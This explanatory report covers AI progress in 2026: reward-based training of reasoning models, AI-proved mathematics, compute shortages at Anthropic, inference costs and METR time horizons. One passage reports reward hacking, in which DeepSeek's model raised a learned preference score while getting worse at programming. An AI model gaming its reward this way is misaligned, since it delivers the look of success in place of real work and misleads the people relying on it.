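During training, DeepSeek's model raised its share of right answers on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the share to 86.7%. The model also learned to write much longer reasoning and to go back over its own work. Its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training, so some of the gain came from using more compute on each answer.

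*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in Nature, reports that training took 101,000 chip-hours and cost about $202,000. That is 3.6% of the chip-hours DeepSeek used to train the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3. The 26,000 maths questions averaged 122 tokens each, so they contained about 3 million tokens in total, compared with 14.8 trillion in pre-training.

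Memorised answers explain little of the result. DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed, scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and 75% on the 2025 AIME, which was released after the model was trained.

But the method needed a good base model. DeepSeek-V3 had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME when trained with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead. Compute had replaced human solutions, but pre-training still relied on human text.

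### From competition answers to research proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of the training questions because they are hard to check, but research mathematics consists mostly of proofs. Proof checkers such as Lean automate the checking. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and a small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Each attempt therefore scores 1 or 0, just as a competition answer does. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system this way, and in 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

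Every proof that Lean accepts can also become new training text without a human checking the reasoning. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone mistranslates the theorem, a valid proof of the formal statement may be useless.

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous research problems. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

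*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which are often easy to check, made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results.

The public accounts of these results cover the proofs and how people checked them, but not the training questions, rewards or compute. For example, we know that Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture with a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, but not how it trained the model. Verifiable rewards probably contributed to the 2026 results, since they are a standard way to train models for mathematics. But it isn't clear whether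 Lean provided rewards during training or only checked the finished proofs.

### Whether the training creates new ability

Some researchers think that pre-training supplies the ability and that training with rewards only makes the model use it more reliably. The best-known evidence is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compared base models with their reward-trained versions over many attempts at each problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

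Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths questions, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of those problems.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens accounted for a small model's gain from reinforcement learning, which had raised its AIME score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" was alone enough to recover 35%. But the substitutions also nearly doubled the length of the answers, so a small share of tokens can change the course of the reasoning.

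The case for new ability rests on problems with many steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* by training models on single operations in invented algebra systems and then giving them problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the success rates of the individual steps.

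The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an ability. A model with a 0.24% chance of success will probably fail 128 times in a row but will probably succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. On longer problems the distinction hardly matters. In a 500-step proof with no chance to correct mistakes, a model that is right 90% of the time at each step has about a 1 in 10^23 chance of finishing. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 61%. Even if the base model could in principle produce the proof, nobody could run enough attempts to find it.

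Reinforcement learning also has trouble with problems that a model never solves, because the advantages are all zero when every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. When they then added a teacher's solutions to 20 hard problems in each of three rounds, the share rose by 9.8 points, so a few outside solutions can help a model solve problems that it can't learn from its own attempts.

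Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they can't show how the 2026 proofs came about. On balance, the evidence suggests that training with rewards mostly builds on what the model learned in pre-training, but can still produce results the base model would never reach in practice.

### Slow, costly and unreliable checks

A maths answer takes a fraction of a second to check, while a change to a large program may need a long series of tests. Because of this delay, DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and DeepSeek-R1 improved only modestly on DeepSeek-V3 in that area. A check that needs a laboratory experiment is slower still, and each attempt costs money.

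Writing and general advice often have no agreed right answer, so DeepSeek trained another model on 66,000 pairs of answers to predict which answer in a pair people would prefer, and used its scores as rewards. In one run, the scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming. This is reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's training.

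Even automatic checks can be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and found substantial problems in 59.4% of them, according to Huxiu's *AI数据公司融资升温* (2026). A model can also give a right answer with bad reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer is not enough to make a model's reasoning checkable.

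Live websites cause another problem. The same search can return different results each time, so an agent could do everything right and still get no reward. Ding and Wang calculate that if each step of a six-step purchase works 90% of the time, the whole purchase works only 53% of the time.

### The market for tasks and checks

Developers now buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to grade the results. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint in which a model practises making slides. Consultants or designers might write the grading rules. For programming, vendors buy companies' old code, including the bugs and the engineers' fixes.

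Mercor, one of the largest vendors, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that develop AI models. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year (茄子, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, 2026). In July it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments, and in November investors valued it at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Its rival Surge AI has also passed $1 billion in revenue.

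China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this covers data labelling in general and that nobody has published a separate figure for environments. Huxiu reports prices of up to 3,000 yuan (about $450) for a record of one user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. Buyers have become stricter, and some blacklist vendors that supply poor data.

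Much of the money goes to experts. Mercor pays them $111 an hour on average, while the average AI trainer earns $31, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Their tasks can go out of date quickly, because a problem has no further training value once a model always solves it. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who works for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees ChatGPT solve them in half an hour.

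### Transfer to work without a check

If training on mathematics also made models better at writing or giving advice, developers would need fewer checks for those tasks. DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-R1 before and after a stage that rewarded it mainly for right answers to checkable questions:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (programming) | 6.7 | 25.6 |
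| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning) | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The model improved greatly on questions with definite answers but hardly at all on open-ended requests. A later stage that included rewards for human preferences raised its scores on two open-ended tests, AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. This is only one model from early 2025, and other models judge both tests, so the scores are imprecise. Still, the results suggest that transfer from definite-answer questions to open-ended requests is limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise allows that AI might get much better at AI research tasks without improving at most other valuable work.

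### Whether reliable checks are now the scarce data

The market gives some support to the idea that reliable checks are now scarcer than text. Experts who can write and grade hard tasks earn several times the usual rate, and the chief executive of Mercor says AI companies want three to four times as much work as it can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but Mercor's revenue suggests strong demand.

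Mathematics is an exception because the proof checker Lean can check as many proofs as a developer can generate. Compute, the base model and the supply of suitably hard problems are more likely to limit progress there.

Developers can also automate some of the work of making checks. DeepSeek had a model write test cases for 7,655 programming problems, then kept the tests that accepted correct programs and caught faulty ones. This worked because people had already submitted programs that DeepSeek knew to be right or wrong. A field without such records would first need experts to produce them.

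Chips also remain a larger expense than checks. Mercor's revenue, even at June's rate, is less than a quarter of the yearly depreciation on Colossus 2. Checks could still be scarce, because a developer may be unable to buy a reliable one for a legal strategy or a history essay at any price. Most likely, a lack of checks limits progress in work of that kind, while compute remains the tighter limit in mathematics. If so, models should start to improve much faster in a field once it gets a cheap and reliable check, even if the supply of text about it stays the same.

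## The 2026 shortage of capacity to run models

Customers give more work to models they find useful, and that work takes chip time. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had more demand than its chips could serve. The prospectus it published that October, ahead of selling shares to the public, provides good evidence on its position.

### Anthropic's search for chips

Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest rate of sales, scaled up to a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the growth came from Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Heavy users began to hit usage limits in the middle of their work. Anthropic lowered the limits at peak hours and rewarded use at quieter times, and some users moved to Codex, OpenAI's rival product.

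In April Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. The Amazon deal covers up to 5 GW, and about 3.5 GW of Google's TPUs will arrive between 2027 and 2031, according to InterCapital's *meet the father of claude*. Amazon aimed to have only 1 GW of its share running in 2026, so these contracts did little to help customers who were hitting limits that spring.

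Colossus 1 in Memphis was already running when Anthropic agreed in May to rent all of it. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) puts the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, for more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 MW. The site is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the contract added about a quarter to that total. Anthropic promptly doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and stopped reducing them at peak hours.

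It probably paid a large premium for the speed. A fee of $1.25 billion a month for 300,000 H100-equivalents works out to $5.70 an hour for each, nearly three times the $2 that DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of its training run. The true rate is lower because the fee also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI, too, suspects a large premium.

Prices rose for other customers too. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year. That is a strong sign of scarcity, because the rent of a given chip normally falls as better ones come out. In late October, Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still paying higher prices for scarce computing power. Its arrangement with SpaceX has also grown to about $3.1 billion a month, with full capacity due in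 December. Prices probably hadn't fallen back much by the autumn, though one customer's contracts don't show the market rate reliably.

Anthropic is finding it harder to get capacity from the big cloud companies because they increasingly see it as a competitor, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Anthropic has started leasing data centres and filling them with its own chips. By November its spending commitments came to about $895 billion, nearly all for compute, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026).

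Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27% of this went on serving paying customers. At least 66% went on training, research and internal use. The usage limits in the spring were partly a choice, because Anthropic runs all this work on one shared pool of chips and could have relaxed the limits by doing less research.

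### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model handles a request in two phases, called prefill and decode. In prefill it processes the prompt, and the chip can apply each parameter it fetches to thousands of tokens. In decode it generates the answer, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token.

A chip can do arithmetic much faster than its memory can supply the data. An Nvidia GB200 rack, which has 72 chips, performs up to 7.2 × 10^17 operations a second with 4-bit numbers and reads 576 terabytes a second from memory, or 1,250 operations for every byte read. A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte, and writing one token for one user takes two operations per parameter, or four per byte, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Arithmetic speed is the limit when the model reads an 8,000-token prompt, which takes 32,000 operations per byte if the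 model uses every parameter for each token.

Users in a batch share each reading of the model's parameters, but each user needs a separate store of keys and values, called the KV cache. Patel and Singh calculate that one user's cache for Llama 3 70B would take 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at about 128,000. The model's parameters take 140 gigabytes, so the caches of four users at the longer length would take more memory than the model. The chip has to read a user's whole cache again to generate each new token.

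This is why inference needs a lot of fast memory, and why the memory shortage mattered for serving users as well as building chips.

### Epoch AI's model of a 72-chip rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a GB200 rack can write in a second. It assumes that the rack runs Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Every user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The central simplification is that arithmetic and data movement happen side by side, so that only the slower one counts:

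time = the larger of (time for arithmetic) and (time for moving data)

This is reasonable because a chip can load the parameters for the next layer while it calculates the current one.

For a batch of B users, the arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user: 1 millisecond to read the prompt and 0.5 to write the answer. When reading the prompt, the active parameters need 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 = 5.1 × 10^14 operations, which take 0.7 milliseconds at the rack's peak speed. Comparing the tokens with one another takes most of the rest of the reading time.

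Moving the data takes a large fixed amount of time. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.87 milliseconds. It has to read them once for the prompts and once for each of the 1,000 tokens in the answers, which takes 869 milliseconds in total, however many users share the batch. Reading the caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per user.

While the rack writes one batch of answers, its spare arithmetic units can start reading the next batch of prompts. With this trick, known as chunked prefill, the formula becomes:

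time for a batch = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

The two are equal at B = 869. The formula gives these speeds:

| Users in the batch | Time for the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to about 870 users, a larger batch increases the rack's total output because each read of the parameters serves more users. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully occupied, so extra users only slow everyone down. With 25,000-token prompts, the units reach this limit at about 130 users because the arithmetic grows faster than the data movement.

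Epoch AI also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. With these refinements, the theoretical output is a little over 600,000 tokens a second.

Real racks are slower because chips also have to communicate and software is imperfect. Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, on Nvidia chips. The runs came from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as an independent benchmark of AI chips and serving software. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This reduced the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second, about 65% of the theoretical figure, as expected when arithmetic is the limit.

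The fit makes the estimate much more credible, but the fastest test runs used far fewer than 72 chips, so the figure for a full rack is an extrapolation and could easily be too high. When Epoch AI later checked a related model against tests of Kimi K3, actual output on the newer GB300 was about half the prediction.

### World capacity, and why agents are expensive

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025, which together made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. If they all ran Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI estimates that they could write:

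| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Capacity is 40 times lower in the last row than in the first, although the prompt is only 16 times as long. Reading the longer prompt takes 16 times as much computation with the parameters and 256 times as many comparisons between tokens.

Agents tend to have long contexts because everything they read and write stays in the text they must take into account at the next step. Requests for the coding tasks in a benchmark described by NVIDIA range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000. Long sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens.

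But the estimate for long contexts assumes that the model reads all 128,000 tokens from scratch for every 1,000 it writes. An agent's context changes little between steps, so a company can keep the KV cache and process only the new tokens. *Industrialising Intelligence* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a finding by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, came from stored prompts. The 500 million figure is therefore too low for many agents.

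### The electricity for one agent task

Suppose an agent repairs a large program in 100 steps and writes 1,000 tokens in each, for a total of 100,000. It runs on a GB200 rack that draws 145 kW excluding cooling, the figure used earlier in the comparison with Huawei's system.

With a short context of 8,000 tokens, the rack writes 400,000 tokens a second, so the task takes a quarter of a second of rack time, or 18 chip-seconds, and uses 36 kilojoules (10 Wh). With 128,000 tokens read from scratch at each step, the rack writes only about 10,000 tokens a second if it slows by the same factor of 40 as in the world estimate. The task then takes 10 seconds of rack time and uses 400 Wh.

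If the rack keeps the long context cached in memory, its speed is limited mainly by how fast it can read the cache. Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. At 30% of its peak memory speed, the rack can read those 4.5 gigabytes about 38,000 times a second, producing one token each time. This rough estimate omits the time spent reading parameters, which would lower the figure, and speculative decoding, which would raise it.

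| | Short context | Long context, read from scratch | Long context, kept in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, whole rack | 400,000 | 10,000 | about 38,000 |
| Chip time | 18 seconds | 12 minutes | about 3 minutes |
| Electricity | 10 Wh | 400 Wh | about 100 Wh |

The user would wait much longer than this, because many people share the rack. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest acceptable speed, writing 100,000 tokens takes 48 minutes.

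At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 4 cents even in the most expensive case. A $40,000 chip that lasts four years costs $1.14 an hour, so 12 minutes of its time costs 23 cents, nearly six times as much. Cheaper electricity would barely lower the price of an agent's work, but better use of memory could make it several times lower.

### Whether demand is outgrowing supply

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens grows 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length, while demand grows about tenfold. If so, demand should soon exceed capacity and push up the price of using large models. The supply estimate is based on chip sales and hardware specifications, and the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for the demand estimate.

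Google processed over 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion a month a year later, according to Heffernan. That is 6.7-fold growth, not tenfold, after about 50-fold growth the year before. Google's demand is still growing about twice as fast as supply, but the gap is smaller than in the headline comparison.

The count also treats all tokens alike, though many of Google's probably come from short search summaries, which a small model can write with little computation. Better methods make the count even harder to interpret, because they let small models take over work from large ones but also make new uses worth paying for. Showing properly that a shortage is coming would require knowing how fast demand is growing for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, and the companies don't publish that.

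Total traffic is also well below the estimated capacity. The newsletter Exponential View puts it at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, including the tokens that models read. If models read 25 tokens for each one they write, they write about 190 million a second. That is only 3% of the 6 billion output tokens a second that Nvidia's racks could produce. Even if demand grew tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, traffic would take about three years to reach capacity.

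Companies could still run short in 2026 because most of those chips were not available to serve popular models. Companies use many of them to train models or to select what people see on social media. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some leading models are also probably much larger than Kimi K2.6, and a company needs enough chips for its busiest hour. Anthropic did have a shortage, but that didn't mean the world as a whole had too few chips for all the tokens people wanted.

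Epoch AI's strongest case for a wider shortage concerns software engineers, about 14 million of whom use AI every day. If they all used it as heavily as Meta's employees do, or as heavily as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Much of that range is above the 500 million available at long context. But the upper figure assumes that every engineer spends the maximum of $300 a day, which very few employers would pay.

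Agents account for a growing share of the traffic to language models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures reported in November that they account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a platform for developers. Agents' use there had grown 37-fold since early February, while people's had grown only fivefold. Menlo Ventures is an investor in OpenRouter, and the platform isn't typical of the whole market, but the shift towards agents is plausible and makes the supply of memory more important.

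### Faster growth in capacity for agents

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a new measure of capacity that fits this kind of work better. It counts how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that, by this measure, the capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their peak speed with 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6-fold.

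The difference comes mainly from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. These chips have more and faster memory than their predecessors, better connections between chips and support for 4-bit numbers. A GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 to run agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak computing speed but 73% of its capacity to run agents.

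NVIDIA advertises an even larger gain, up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as on the H200. But NVIDIA sells the chips and chose the best result for one model at one required speed, so Epoch AI's figure is a safer guide to typical gains. Epoch AI's figure still only describes what the hardware could do and leaves out differences in software.

Growth of 4.6-fold brings supply closer to demand than the earlier estimate of 3.4-fold did, but supply probably won't keep growing that fast. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year before. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, should raise capacity per chip about 2.2-fold, far less than the eightfold gain that came with the GB300.

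### Whether chips still limit Anthropic

Anthropic's own accounts suggest that its position changed during 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives the revenue figures. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives compute spending for the third quarter, and spending for the first two quarters can be calculated from the prospectus.

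| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Spending on compute | about $3.4 billion | about $5.6 billion | nearly $10 billion |

In the second quarter, revenue grew much faster than spending on compute. That fits a company whose chips are fully used and whose customers will pay more to use them, although more efficient models also helped. In the third quarter, spending on compute rose by about 75% and revenue by only 45%, so a lack of new chips is unlikely to be the main reason growth slowed.

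Weaker demand for Claude is a better explanation for the slowdown. Hindustan Times reports that companies have begun to cap their engineers' spending on AI and that daily use of OpenAI's Codex has risen tenfold since early August. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

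The accounts can't settle the question, because some of the extra compute went to research and some of the extra spending reflects higher prices. Anthropic states in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its compute. A shortage of chips clearly limited its sales in the spring. By the autumn, competition and customers' budgets probably mattered at least as much.

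## Software engineering: from computing power to finished work

Programmers accounted for much of the demand that exceeded the capacity of Anthropic's chips in early 2026. Software engineering is probably the occupation where language models do the most work, so it offers the best evidence on how much human labour computing can replace.

The usual measure of a model's ability comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

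### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and a program that scores the result. METR times the tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the mean is two hours). When a task has no reliable timing, METR uses an estimate.

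A model then attempts every task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

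Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, roughly fits this pattern. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts its 50% horizon at about 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

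A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks near its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

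### The latest values

Most of the figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits it to the news site The Information.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
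| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about a working week |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The pace has since increased. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, from METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

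The choice of tasks affects this rate. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. But the acceleration is probably real, because Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it in several other measures, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024.

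Even people close to the data have been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours, about a working week. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

### What the measure leaves out

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that they rarely involve other people, limited resources or mistakes that are hard to undo. He concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR accepts much of the criticism but not the conclusion. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's 8-hour day. It also found similar exponential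 growth in horizons in other fields, though from different starting points.

METR tested this in its November update by adding tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matches the pattern in training, where rewards work best for tasks a computer can check.

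Long tasks were also scarce until the update. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon therefore ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain human timings. Plausible errors in the timings could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. So the growth rate is much more reliable than any single value, unless the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, which can't be checked with the public data.

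Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This suggests that the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 was less impressive than it looked, and that the rise since then was more impressive.

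Automatic scoring can also exaggerate success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the scoring program had passed. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that people who maintain real software rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, for reasons such as poor quality or ignoring the project's conventions. An engineer could fix some of these changes quickly, so a rejected change is not always wasted work.

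### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies have started to publish how often agents succeed at work done by the companies' own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The other two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, using typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
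| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points gives only a rough estimate, but by that estimate the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became able to do many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Naam, using more detailed data, also puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting OpenAI's figures upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His figure for Google is 9 minutes.

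GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks about a working week long in METR's tests, about 18 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI. Much of the gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR times people who are new to the code, and someone who knows it can be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. Messier work at OpenAI could account for the rest. OpenAI also warns that its staff may give agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

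Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. An average horizon is therefore a poor guide to how well agents will do a particular job.

### How the horizon depends on compute

Training compute has grown along with the time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute too. Compute therefore contributes twice:

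growth rate of horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

The growth rates are logarithmic. The constant e is the percentage by which the horizon rises with 1% more training compute, and r is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of compute for experiments. The paper estimates e at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for r, so the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

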